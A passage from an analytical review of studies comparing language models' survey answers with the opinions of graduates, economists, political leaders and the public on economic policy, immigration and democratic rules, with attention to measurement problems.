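The household-income gap is medium-sized by the usual conventions of social science, but it compares the two ends of the scale, and most people are somewhere in between. The education gap also compares the two ends. It is below 0.85 standard deviations, and part of it comes from people with doctorates, who are a small minority everywhere. The gap between graduates in general and everyone else is probably much smaller.

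On a question with five options, an answer one step closer to the model's is worth 0.2, so a gap of 0.0385 is equivalent to being one step closer on about one question in five. This tilt towards better-off people is consistent but mild, and it is little help in predicting how well a model will match any particular person. With 50,116 respondents, even very small gaps can be statistically clear, so the narrow confidence intervals do not make the gaps more important.

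### Country, social position and politics

Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. For every model, country explained about as much as all fifteen social traits combined, or more. Country and the traits together explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), which left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

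People in Scandinavia and central Europe matched the models best, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries matched them worst. Social differences between countries, such as Sweden having more graduates and fewer poor people than Bulgaria, seem to explain little of this. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same social mix, the gaps between countries hardly changed. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0168 to 0.0143 for Mistral Large, where the change was largest. Swedes would apparently still match the models better than Bulgarians of the same education, income and religion.

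For the question of elites, correcting the gaps between social groups for country matters more. These gaps pool respondents from all 30 countries, and people who live comfortably are more common in Sweden than in Bulgaria, so part of the household-income gap is a gap between countries. The same is true of the religious gap, since Protestants are concentrated in the north and Orthodox Christians in the south-east. But country can't account for everything, because adding the social traits improved the predictions. For DeepSeek V4, the share of variation explained rose from at most 22% to 27.8%. Statistical models that allowed the traits to interact with each other and with country did only moderately better than simple additive ones, which suggests that social position works in much the same way across Europe.

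The balance also depends on the questions asked. On the 21 questions about personal values, country explained far less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions partly capture each country's political climate and media. A study with more questions about public issues will tend to find larger differences between countries, whichever models it tests.

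The more serious complication is that several questions concern gay rights and equality between men and women, and most models either refuse to answer these or favour equal rights. Wightman and colleagues think this may explain why religious people match the models less well, and possibly the difference between men and women too. It could also explain some of the education gap, because graduates in many rich countries are more liberal on these subjects.

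Their results can't separate these explanations because the fifteen traits don't include party or left-right position, though they do include interest in politics, which was associated with higher match scores. But the survey asked respondents to place themselves between left and right, so researchers could use the same data to compare left-wing non-graduates with right-wing graduates.

### Results that fit the claim badly

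In the European study, people living on farms or elsewhere in the countryside matched the models better than people in any other type of place, scoring 0.0145 above the average. People in suburbs also scored higher than people in big cities. This could be another effect of country, if the rural respondents live disproportionately in countries that match well. Otherwise it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that models simply reproduce the opinions of urban professionals.

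The match was better for people who used the internet most or least than for those in between. A high match for heavy users makes sense if they write more of the text that models learn from, but that can't explain the match with people who are hardly online. The result is not very reliable, since 22.5% of respondents had no figure for time online. Data were also missing for 20.8% on income and 12.3% on occupation, so the class differences are somewhat uncertain too.

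The higher scores for women don't fit some versions of the claim either. Men make up a larger share of political and business decision-makers than of the public, so models that reproduced decision-makers' views might be expected to match men better. The questions on equality more likely explain why women score higher.

All the prompts were in English, although most respondents had answered in other languages. Wightman and colleagues cite evidence that the survey measures values fairly consistently across countries, but they did not test whether the models' answers change with the language of the prompt. English prompts might exaggerate the Western tilt. They could also widen the education gap, because educated Europeans read more English than less educated Europeans do. Britain and Ireland, where most respondents answered in English, offer a partial check, since a language mismatch could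 not explain an education gap within either country.

Outside this study, few recent tests separate people by education or class, and some of those don't find the expected gap. The seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives* favoured the opinions of less educated people and those with incomes under $30,000. This evidence against the gap is stronger for income than for education, because the models were more consistent in how they ranked the income groups. The average rank correlation between models was 0.91 for income and 0.42 for education, where 1 would be full agreement.

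*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, with American respondents on 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Without a persona, the models matched middle-income and high-income people about equally well. This is weak evidence against an income gap, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the European result depends mostly on people at the bottom of the income scale, not on differences between the middle and the top.

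### Predicting graduates' opinions is a different test

Some results that seem to support a match with elites are about how accurately a model predicts the opinions of a person described to it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero gave six models further training on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as each person's age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from the same kind of details.

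The best model, Llama 2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models predicted graduates' choices more accurately than non-graduates'. Gudiño-Rosero had balanced the two groups for this comparison, so the gap did not arise because graduates dominated the training data. The models also predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists.

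These results first appeared in 2024 and the models are old: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B. The reported margins of error also look too small. Llama 2's accuracy has a reported margin of 0.14 percentage points, but chance variation among roughly 4,360 test choices would alone produce one of about 1.3 points, and more if each volunteer's choices resemble one another. The differences between graduates and non-graduates are statistically significant by the study's own tests, but probably less certain than those tests imply.

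Even a large and certain difference in accuracy would not show that the models share graduates' opinions. A model can predict the answers of people whose views differ completely from its default stance. Accuracy also depends on how predictable people are. If graduates' choices follow their declared politics more closely, any method will predict them better, even a simple rule with no opinions of its own. Gudiño-Rosero had such a rule, which assigned Lula's policies to people on the left and Bolsonaro's to people on the right. Applying it to graduates and non-graduates separately would show how much of the gap comes from differences in how predictable the volunteers are.

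A model may predict one party's opinions more accurately even though its own default answers are closer to the other party's. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, gave models the profiles of 2,457 respondents to an American election survey and asked them to predict each person's view on abortion. GPT-4o predicted correctly for 60% of Republicans but only 22% of Democrats, because it underestimated how liberal Democrats were. Yet GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on the OpinionQA questions.

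Qi and colleagues also used 2,000 respondents from a Chinese online survey. The largest differences by class were on a question about whether rich people deserve better medical services. It had four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | No degree | Degree | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 33% | 12% | 42% | 50% |
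| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 33% | 14% | 54% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 33% | 11% | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 57% | 42% |

The first three models were only slightly more accurate for graduates, and for poor people they did much worse than random guessing. They must have repeatedly predicted an opinion that few poor people hold, which looks more like a stereotype than a lack of information. The sample also doesn't represent China as a whole well, since 83% of the respondents had degrees.

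When the profile specified no degree, Qwen2.5 gave the same answer about 96% of the time, whatever else the profile contained. Because that answer was a common one, the model's accuracy was almost equal for people with and without degrees, which made it look fairer. Equal accuracy across education groups therefore does not prove that a model represents their opinions equally well, and studies should report the predicted answers as well as the scores.

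Predictions from newer models are no more reliable as a guide to people's opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four language models with a simple lookup that predicts a person's answer from demographic traits alone. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model, a version of Claude Sonnet, did no better, while a standard statistical model reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the four language models were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup.

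## Markets and trade: economists, voters and models

On most survey questions, graduates and other people give similar answers, so it is hard to tell which group a model resembles. But economists and the public differ by tens of percentage points on tariffs, price controls and company profits, and their disagreement doesn't follow the usual left-right divide. Questions about economic policy are therefore a good test of whether a model's answers are closest to those of the left, subject experts or the mass public.

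### Where economists and the public disagree

In 1996, the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy put the same 37 questions to 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates. *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (Caplan, 2001) gives the average answers. Many questions asked whether a possible problem was no reason (0), a minor reason (1) or a major reason (2) why the economy was not doing better. For companies sending jobs overseas, the public averaged 1.59 and economists 0.47. For excessive business profits, the averages were 1.27 and 0.17. When asked about a recent rise in petrol prices, 89% of economists but only 27% of the public attributed it to supply and demand rather than oil companies' pursuit of profit.

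The public was also more hostile to taxes than economists were, averaging 1.50 for "taxes are too high" against the economists' 0.78, so it was not simply to their left. More of the economists were Democrats (38%) than Republicans (20%). Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that economists favour markets "despite their mild left-wing ideology". In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002), he rejects the idea that the disagreement only reflects economists' own interests, and finds that their politics doesn't explain it either.

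Among the public, better-educated people answered more like economists, while conservatives and people on high incomes did not. Graduates and the rich often go together in studies of language models, but on these questions a model that matches graduates should lean towards economists' views, while one that matches the rich need not.

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared representative samples of about 1,000 American households with 41 professors on an expert panel run by the University of Chicago. Across 19 statements, the share who agreed differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap tended to be larger where economists agreed among themselves, although 19 statements are too few to establish that firmly. Politics explained little of the gap, which still averaged 30 points when the comparison was limited to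 Democrats who trusted markets, whose general outlook resembled the economists'.

In 2024, the Wall Street Journal asked 750 registered voters about the presidential candidates' economic proposals, and 39 economists on the same Chicago panel answered identical questions. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the results. The tariff figures below come from that comparison, and the other figures come from Sapienza and Zingales.

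| Statement or proposal | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Closer to the free-market side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NAFTA trade agreement left Americans better off on average | 46% | 95% | Economists |
| "Buy American" rules raise manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% | Economists |
| Tariffs of up to 20% on all imports | 47% | 0% | Economists |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% | Public |
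| The benefits of the 2008 bank bailouts outweighed the costs | 39% | 70% | Public |
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 56% | 51% | About equal |

About four-fifths of voters in the 2024 poll supported Donald Trump's plan to stop taxing tips, which Kamala Harris had adopted, while 87% of economists disapproved. Public approval of Harris's proposed ban on grocery price gouging exceeded disapproval by 49 points, but only 13% of economists approved. However, 64% of economists agreed with the public in backing a $35 cap on insulin prices, and most supported raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28%. Economists usually favor markets more than the public does on trade and price controls, but often not on taxes or government spending in a crisis.

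Some of the gap in the 2013 comparison comes from wording. According to the online appendix by Sapienza and Zingales, *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans*, the economists' question about ending tax relief on mortgage interest specified matching cuts in tax rates, which the public's version didn't mention. Economists were 54 points more favourable than the public, but the two groups were judging different policies.

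In *The People and the Experts*, Nordhaus and Rivers (2023) gave identical questions to 2,056 Americans and 36 economists on the Chicago panel. On a scale from −1 to +1, economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04 for the view that the gains from free trade far outweigh its effects on jobs. Economists also strongly favoured taxing carbon emissions, while the public was neutral. About 15% of the public changed their minds when the question was reversed, which means that many people's views on these subjects are weak.

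One of the largest gaps between economists and the public is over price gouging. Economics Observatory reports that 80% of the public with an opinion wanted to outlaw it at large companies, compared with 7% of economists. The public sample had only 100 people, but the 2024 poll also found a gap in the same direction. The two groups almost agreed on securing supplies of semiconductors, so the public doesn't always disagree with a consensus among economists.

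All these comparisons except the 1996 survey use the same Chicago panel, so "economists" mostly means about 40 professors at elite American universities. The later studies are also less independent of one another than they look.

Telling people what economists think doesn't close the gap. When Sapienza and Zingales did so, agreement that NAFTA had been good for Americans rose only from 46% to 51%, and agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 43%. They also asked people who preferred fuel-efficiency rules to a petrol tax whether they would switch if the government promised to cut their other taxes in return. Only 17% said they would, and about half of the others said they didn't trust the government to keep that promise. So at least part of the disagreement is about whether the economists' assumptions would hold in practice.

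### What models know about economists' opinions

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with the Chicago panel and its European and finance counterparts. The data contain 45,983 answers by 179 economists to 885 propositions published between 2011 and 2026. The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to pick one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Because the prompt assigned this persona, a good match shows knowledge of expert opinion, and the same model could still support tariffs without the persona.

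The table gives the percentage of propositions on which each model chose the economists' most common answer.

| Developer | Best match | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.0 Flash, 64.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61.2% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 58.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 63.6% | GPT-4o, 61.4% | GPT-5.1, 58.3% |
| xAI | Grok 3, 59.3% | Grok 4, 59.0% | Grok 4.1, 45.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 57.6% | Claude 3 Haiku, 56.8% |
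| DeepSeek | R1, 56.1% | V3 Chat, 54.8% | Reasoner, 51.6% |

Individual economists matched the most common answer 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did. Always giving the most common answer raises the match rate, so a higher rate doesn't make the models better economists.

These rates also understate how often models and economists were on the same side. Economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time and the models only 0.1%, so a model that merely agreed counted as wrong whenever strong agreement was the most common answer. Excluding "no opinion" answers, economists agreed or strongly agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the models. Counting answers one step away as matches is too generous, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on 96.6% of propositions by that measure, but it answered "uncertain" about a third of the time, and "uncertain" is one step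 from both "agree" and "disagree".

Gürdal and Torul suggest that post-training suppresses strong opinions that remain in the models' written reasons, but their evidence is weak. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each of the five answers to every question, then measured how closely each model's reasons resembled the samples. On average, this method gave "strongly agree" a probability of 22.3%, but it gave every option between 14% and 24%, not far from the 20% that an uninformative measure would give each.

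The models matched economists less well on questions that divided economists. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the most common answer is harder to predict when it is only slightly more common than the next. Accuracy also declined on questions from after 2019, but the estimated yearly trend shrank by about 74% once Gürdal and Torul adjusted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. On the most contested third of questions, two models gave the same answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for two economists. Part of that difference arises because the models avoid "strongly agree", which leaves them fewer ways to disagree.

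Memorization may also have helped the models, because the panel publishes its votes online. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale for questions published after its training data ended, though Claude 3 Haiku's did not. All the models did worse, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points, on questions about what governments should do than on questions of fact, which suggests that they reproduce economists' opinions less accurately where values matter more.

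The study also found that most models leaned towards market-oriented economists. Gürdal and Torul class economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as market-oriented, and compare them with a more interventionist camp at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. On the same question, most models agreed more often with the market-oriented camp than with economists outside both camps. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for the interventionist camp. But GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference between the camps, and only 10 of the 15 models agreed more with the market-oriented camp than with the interventionist one.

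The models' written reasons lean the other way, toward intervention. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate Daron Acemoglu, whom they treat as an interventionist, and the market-oriented John Cochrane. On 346 questions where the two imitations clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to the Acemoglu imitation's. An imitation may not match the real economist, so this isn't strong evidence of a left-wing lean, but it suggests that the market-oriented lean is small and depends on the measure.

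### What models favour by default

Few studies have asked models about economic policy without giving them a role to play. The limited evidence on trade suggests that models agree with economists, but it comes from the older models that Fulay and colleagues tested.

A newer study tests models' beliefs about the effects of policies rather than which policies they favour. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. Four models labelled the result that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. For 878 findings, the two expectations differed and one matched the published result. On these findings, the models averaged 70.3% accuracy when the published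 result matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the free-market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the interventionist expectation was correct.

The difference was largest for health care (20.2 percentage points) and welfare (14.7). For trade it was only 1.0 point, though this was based on just 38 findings. In the American election survey, models' liberal tilt was also especially strong on health care and welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on the market side, and recent models generally leaned less towards intervention than older ones.

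Guessing, as well as political bias, could explain why the models were more accurate when the interventionist side was right. That side was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases, and the models' predictions favoured it in 59.5% of the cases where they sided with either camp. A model that had learned which side research more often supports, and guessed that side when unsure, would show the same kind of gap. Lee and colleagues found that the gap remained when they matched findings by difficulty, but that doesn't rule out this kind of guessing. Such guessing would mean the models had learned the balance of published research, which is closer to following experts than to following the left.

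*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which predicted outcomes most affect a model's rating of a policy. GPT-4o mini rated five policies, including trade liberalisation, from 0 to 100, under every combination of good and bad forecasts for seven outcomes. A forecast of high unemployment lowered the rating by 15.9 points on average, greater environmental harm by 14.5 and greater inequality by 14.3. Higher inflation lowered it by 7.1, while higher growth raised it by only 2.9. Four other models, all now old, rated a fiscal stimulus package, and their ratings also changed most with unemployment. Chupilkin interprets these priorities as left of centre.

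That conclusion about growth is doubtful because of how the scenarios were written. Even in the "lower" scenario, growth rose half a percentage point above the baseline, whereas most of the other outcomes improved in one scenario and worsened in the other. Chupilkin also cast the model as a minister or central banker and had no human answers for comparison. Real finance ministers might weigh unemployment just as heavily as the models did.

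Becchetti and Solferino (2025) come closest to a direct comparison with the public. In *Unveiling Biases in AI*, they asked ChatGPT 16 questions from the European Social Survey. When asked to place itself politically, ChatGPT averaged 4.65 on a scale from 1 (far left) to 11 (far right), with 6 as the centre. People who shared its answers were on average 2.84 points further left. This difference was largest on the environment. On the size of government it was not statistically significant, so people who shared ChatGPT's answers there were about as far left as it had placed itself, which is still left of centre.

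Becchetti and Solferino's method probably exaggerates how left-wing ChatGPT was. They compared its answers with the average answers of people at each point on the political scale. Averages are rarely extreme, so an emphatic answer from ChatGPT could fall beyond even the most left-wing group's average, although many individuals gave the same answer. We also can't tell from their results on taxes whether ChatGPT agreed with the left or with economists. One question asked about raising taxes on fossil fuels, and both groups tend to support doing so.

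Broad measures of ideology have the same weakness. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that all the chat models studied made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations for the United States, as judged by GPT-4o mini. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports opposition to free-market policy, but it also groups different proposals under that heading. A model could get these results while agreeing with economists about tariffs. The largest gap in this evidence is on price controls, because none of these studies separately measures models' default stances on them.

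### A test with all three groups

No published study appears to have asked the same economic questions of economists, a representative sample of the public, and models given no persona. Such a test needs more than one question, because the left, economists and the public cannot all give different answers to a single yes-or-no question, but their answers to several questions can form three different patterns.

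Three statements from the 2013 comparison show how this could work. The figures for the left cover Democrats who trusted markets, the only left-leaning group for which Sapienza and Zingales report full results.

| Statement | Left | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy American" rules raise manufacturing employment | Yes (76% agree) | No (11%) | Yes (76%) |
| The benefits of the 2008 bank bailouts outweighed the costs | Yes (61%) | Yes (70%) | No (39%) |
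| School vouchers would benefit most students | No (40%) | Yes (51%) | Yes (56%) |

A model that answered no, yes, yes would match the economists. Yes, yes, no would match the left, and yes, no, yes would match the public. The voucher question is the weakest, since 43% of economists were uncertain or had no opinion. All three questions are also old enough that models could have seen the economists' answers. A new study should use recent proposals and survey all the human groups again, including the left as a whole and graduates of each party. A question about banning price gouging would probably separate economists from the public.

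Researchers should ask each model the questions both with and without an instruction to answer as an economist, to separate its ability to state the expert consensus from the answers it gives by default. Economists, voters and models should all get the same wording. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) uses a suitable format in an experiment where chatbots discuss economic misconceptions with people who hold them. Participants choose between a common misconception and the expert view, then rate how strongly they agree with their choice. Because they choose between two statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one, a tendency to agree with any statement has less effect on the result.

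The questions should also include some on which economists want more government action than the public does, as they did on the bank bailouts. Otherwise, a model that always gave pro-market answers could seem to match economists' opinions.

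## Immigration and democracy: where elites, publics and models stand

Whether a tariff makes a country poorer is partly a question of fact, and economists have evidence on it. How many immigrants a country should admit, or whether a leader may bypass parliament, depends more on values, so if a model disagrees with the public on these questions, it is harder to explain the difference by saying that the model follows experts. Most research on human elites in this area covers political and business decision-makers, not graduates or subject experts.

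### American leaders and the public on immigration

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy think tank, asked American leaders and the general public the same questions for decades, and Kertzer used these paired surveys. Weakliem (2023), in *Elite and Popular Opinion on Illegal Immigration, 1994–2018*, examined a question about how important "controlling and reducing illegal immigration" should be as a foreign-policy goal. The public answered it in ten surveys between 1994 and 2018, and leaders in six. A typical sample of leaders had about 400 people, including members of Congress, senior officials, executives of large companies, editors, academics and union leaders. The mix of professions changed over time (the 2016 sample had 109 academics and seven union leaders), so Weakliem weighted eight professional groups equally.

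The public consistently rated the goal as more important than leaders did. In 1994, it ranked fourth of 17 goals for the public and thirteenth for leaders. In 2016, it ranked eighth of 13 for the public and last for leaders. On a scale from 1 to 3, its importance fell over the 24 years by roughly 0.36 points among the public and 0.24 among leaders, so the gap narrowed but remained large. Weakliem argues that this shared decline counts against the common story of a backlash, in which the public turned against immigration because leaders were too relaxed about it.

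Asking about priorities probably understates the disagreement, because hardly anyone approves of illegal immigration in principle. In CNN polls from 2006 to 2011, only about 4% of Americans wanted more illegal immigrants in the country. In its 2016 surveys, the Council also asked what should happen to illegal immigrants working in the United States. Among members of the public who called reducing illegal immigration very important, 46% would make these workers leave their jobs and the country, compared with 10% of those who called it unimportant. Among leaders, the figures were 10% and 1%, so the leaders most concerned about illegal immigration were no more likely to favour removal than the least concerned members of the public.

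Weakliem found that demographic differences between leaders and the public, including education, explain only a small part of this gap. So graduates seem to be closer to the rest of the public than to leaders on this question, and a model's match with graduates is poor evidence that its answers match leaders' views on immigration.

Weakliem found larger differences between the parties among leaders than among the public, and these differences grew in both groups. Republican leaders also differed from Republicans in the public. In surveys from before Donald Trump's first campaign, 55% of Republicans in the public considered large numbers of immigrants and refugees a critical threat, compared with 16% of Republican leaders, according to Good Authority's *On immigration and trade, it's Republican elites, not Donald Trump*. To test whether a model matches "leaders" on immigration, researchers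 would have to compare it with the leaders and voters of each party separately.

Public opinion on immigration has changed considerably, and differently in each party. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Coming Together or Coming Apart*, which compares 588 leaders with the public of 2018 and 2019, reports that Republican voters had embraced Trump's position on immigration while Democratic voters increasingly rejected it. In 2025, 40% of Democrats favoured more legal immigration, up from 30% a year earlier (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025). The share also rose among independents, from 23% to 29%, but was only 13% among Republicans. In April 2026, most Americans viewed immigrants positively and favoured some form of legal status for undocumented immigrants (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Most Americans Disagree with Trump and the Republican Base on Immigration Policies*, 2026).

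When opinion moves this fast, the date of the survey affects the result. A model that looks more favourable to immigration than the public was in 2022 could be close to the public in 2026.

### European decision-makers and the public

*The Future of Europe* (Raines, Goodwin and Cutts, 2017), a study for the think tank Chatham House, compared 10,195 members of the public in ten European countries with 1,823 people in positions of influence. It took place between December 2016 and February 2017, soon after the refugee crisis. Its elite sample is broader than the Chicago Council's, since it covers politics, the media, business and civil society from local to European level. The main figures exclude Britain, which had voted to leave the EU.

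Members of the public most often named the refugee crisis, bureaucracy and immigration as the EU's greatest failures. People in positions of influence put bureaucracy first by a wide margin, although many also named the other two. People with lower educational qualifications were especially anxious about immigration. But Raines and colleagues found that liberal versus authoritarian values divided the public over the EU much more than economic status or experience of hardship did. A model that matches graduates on immigration could therefore be matching people with liberal values, whether or not education produces those values.

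The two groups also differed in how often they took a side, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers handle neutral answers.

| Statement | Elite: agree / neutral / disagree | Public: agree / neutral / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| EU enlargement has gone too far | 41% / 14% / 44% | 47% / 30% / 22% |
| The EU should become a "United States of Europe" | 40% / 12% / 47% | 30% / 28% / 41% |

On enlargement, the shares of the elite and the public who agree are only 6 points apart. Leaving out neutral answers widens the gap to 20 points, with 48% of the elite and 68% of the public agreeing. On a United States of Europe, leaving them out shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 4. Many tests of language models offer only "support" and "oppose", so comparisons with human opinion depend heavily on whether the human figures include neutral answers.

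The second row also shows that decision-makers can be less committed to a supposedly elite project than their reputation suggests, since more of them opposed a federal Europe than supported it. While 37% wanted a stronger EU, 31% wanted powers returned to member states and 28% preferred no change in the balance of power. Because these decision-makers were divided, a model that enthusiastically backed European integration would not be reproducing a consensus among them.

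### Models' answers on immigration

No study appears to have put the same immigration questions to language models, decision-makers and the public. Aldahoul and colleagues come closest, but they used different material for each group. They compared models with members of Congress on 1,221 floor votes, with Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases and with voters on survey questions.

Four of the survey questions from 2022 concern immigration, including one on halving legal immigration over ten years and one on spending an extra $25 billion on border security. Aldahoul and colleagues scored the answers on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. The median voter scored 0.44. Of the 39 models with usable results, 20 scored 0.00 and two were further left. Sixteen were to the right of the median voter, compared with one on health care. The models are thus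 more divided on immigration than their general liberal lean would suggest, although the typical model is still well to the left of the median voter.

These scores are rough because they are based on four questions. Changing one answer probably moves a model's score by about half the distance between the parties, which would explain why so many models have identical scores. The most extreme score, 1.92 for GLM 5 Turbo, is especially doubtful. When the researchers reworded the prompt, that model took a side on only 19% of the survey's questions, so its score may depend on very few answers.

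The scores also changed between surveys. On the 2024 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4 dropped from 0.50 to −0.04, from slightly right of the median voter to slightly left of the average strong Democrat. The median voter's score barely changed, at 0.41. Some of the models' shift may come from the scale, since the researchers set its end points using each year's respondents. Even so, one set of questions isn't enough to call a model "centrist on immigration".

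*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) covers more countries but older models. The researchers asked five models World Values Survey questions without assigning them a persona. GPT-3.5 agreed that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, as did 71% of Dutch respondents but only 19% of Iraqis. This is a weak measure of support for immigration, because someone can agree that immigration makes a country more diverse and still want less immigration. The study also compared models with whole countries, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 was closer to Dutch decision-makers than to the Dutch public.

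Immigration is a poor issue for testing whether a model's opinions are closer to those of decision-makers or those of the left, because both groups are less worried about it than the median voter. The Chicago Council's full list of goals would be more useful. In 2016, leaders gave more weight than the public to defending allies' security and less to protecting American jobs, and neither priority is a standard left-wing position. If a model matched leaders on those goals as well as on immigration, that would be better evidence that its answers reflect decision-makers' views.

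### Strong stances behind moderate averages

A model can score as moderate because its answers are moderate, because few of them take a position, or because its liberal and conservative answers cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that cancelling out explains much of language models' apparent moderation. They draw on a similar argument about voters, though political scientists still disagree about how many moderate voters hold a mix of strong opinions and how many hold centrist ones.

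The table shows some of their scores from the 2022 survey, on the same scale from strong Democrat (0) to strong Republican (1). The last column is a simple average over all eight issues, including climate, government spending and executive orders, which are not in the table.

| | Immigration | Health care | Gun control | Abortion | Policing | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
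| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 1.05 | −0.34 | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Large | −0.46 | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.34 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.22 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is slightly more conservative than strong Republicans on gun control and more liberal than strong Democrats on health care, yet its simple average is almost exactly the same as the median voter's. Claude Haiku 4.5 has nearly the same average, but its positions are mostly moderate, with one strongly conservative score on immigration. GPT-4o is liberal on almost everything. The average therefore describes GPT-4o's positions fairly well, Haiku's less well and Sonnet's badly.

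In some models, conservative positions do offset liberal ones, but that isn't the main pattern in this survey. Only about 3% of positions were more conservative than the average strong Republican's, too few to balance the roughly half that were to the left of strong Democrats. On the researchers' overall scale, which combines all 46 questions, even Sonnet was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

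The models look moderate beside members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. To find out why, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each of a model's votes as +1 if it matched the majority of one party's side and −1 if it matched the other's, then calculated the variance. With a share p of the votes on one side, the variance is 4p(1 − p), so it is 1 for an even split and 0 if every vote falls on the same side. The median model scored 0.99 on court cases, which means a split of about 55% to 45%, and 0.66 on bills, which means about 79% to 21%. The researchers describe both as essentially an even split, which is right for the cases but not for the bills.

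Even an exactly equal split wouldn't prove that a model holds strong opposing views. The researchers point out that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text. Members of Congress know who sponsored a bill and how their party intends to vote, while a model given only a description may side with each party more or less at random. Random votes and strong but offsetting stances produce the same variance. Rewording the descriptions could help distinguish the two, because a model with a definite stance should mostly stay on the same side.

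### Elites as defenders of democratic rules

The idea that elites protect democracy from the public has a long history in political science. In 1954, during the campaign against suspected communists, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed the American public and about 1,500 local community leaders on the rights of communists, atheists and other unpopular groups. In Weakliem's summary, both groups strongly endorsed principles such as free speech and due process, but leaders applied them more consistently. Education explained part of the difference, but leaders were more tolerant than even educated members of the public.

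Herbert McClosky reached a similar conclusion in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964), which compared delegates to the 1956 party conventions with a national sample of voters. The delegates agreed with one another much more than the voters did on the rules of democratic politics. Voters supported free speech in general terms, but many opposed it when a question described a specific case. Some political scientists concluded from such results that democracy depends more on the convictions of a politically active minority than on those of most citizens, a view that became known as democratic elitism.

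Some of the gap between elites and the public may have come from the format of McClosky's questions, a problem also familiar from tests of language models. Many of the questions were statements that a supporter of democracy should disagree with, and people with less education are more inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Politically experienced people are also more likely to know which answer is respectable, and they risk nothing by giving it in a survey.

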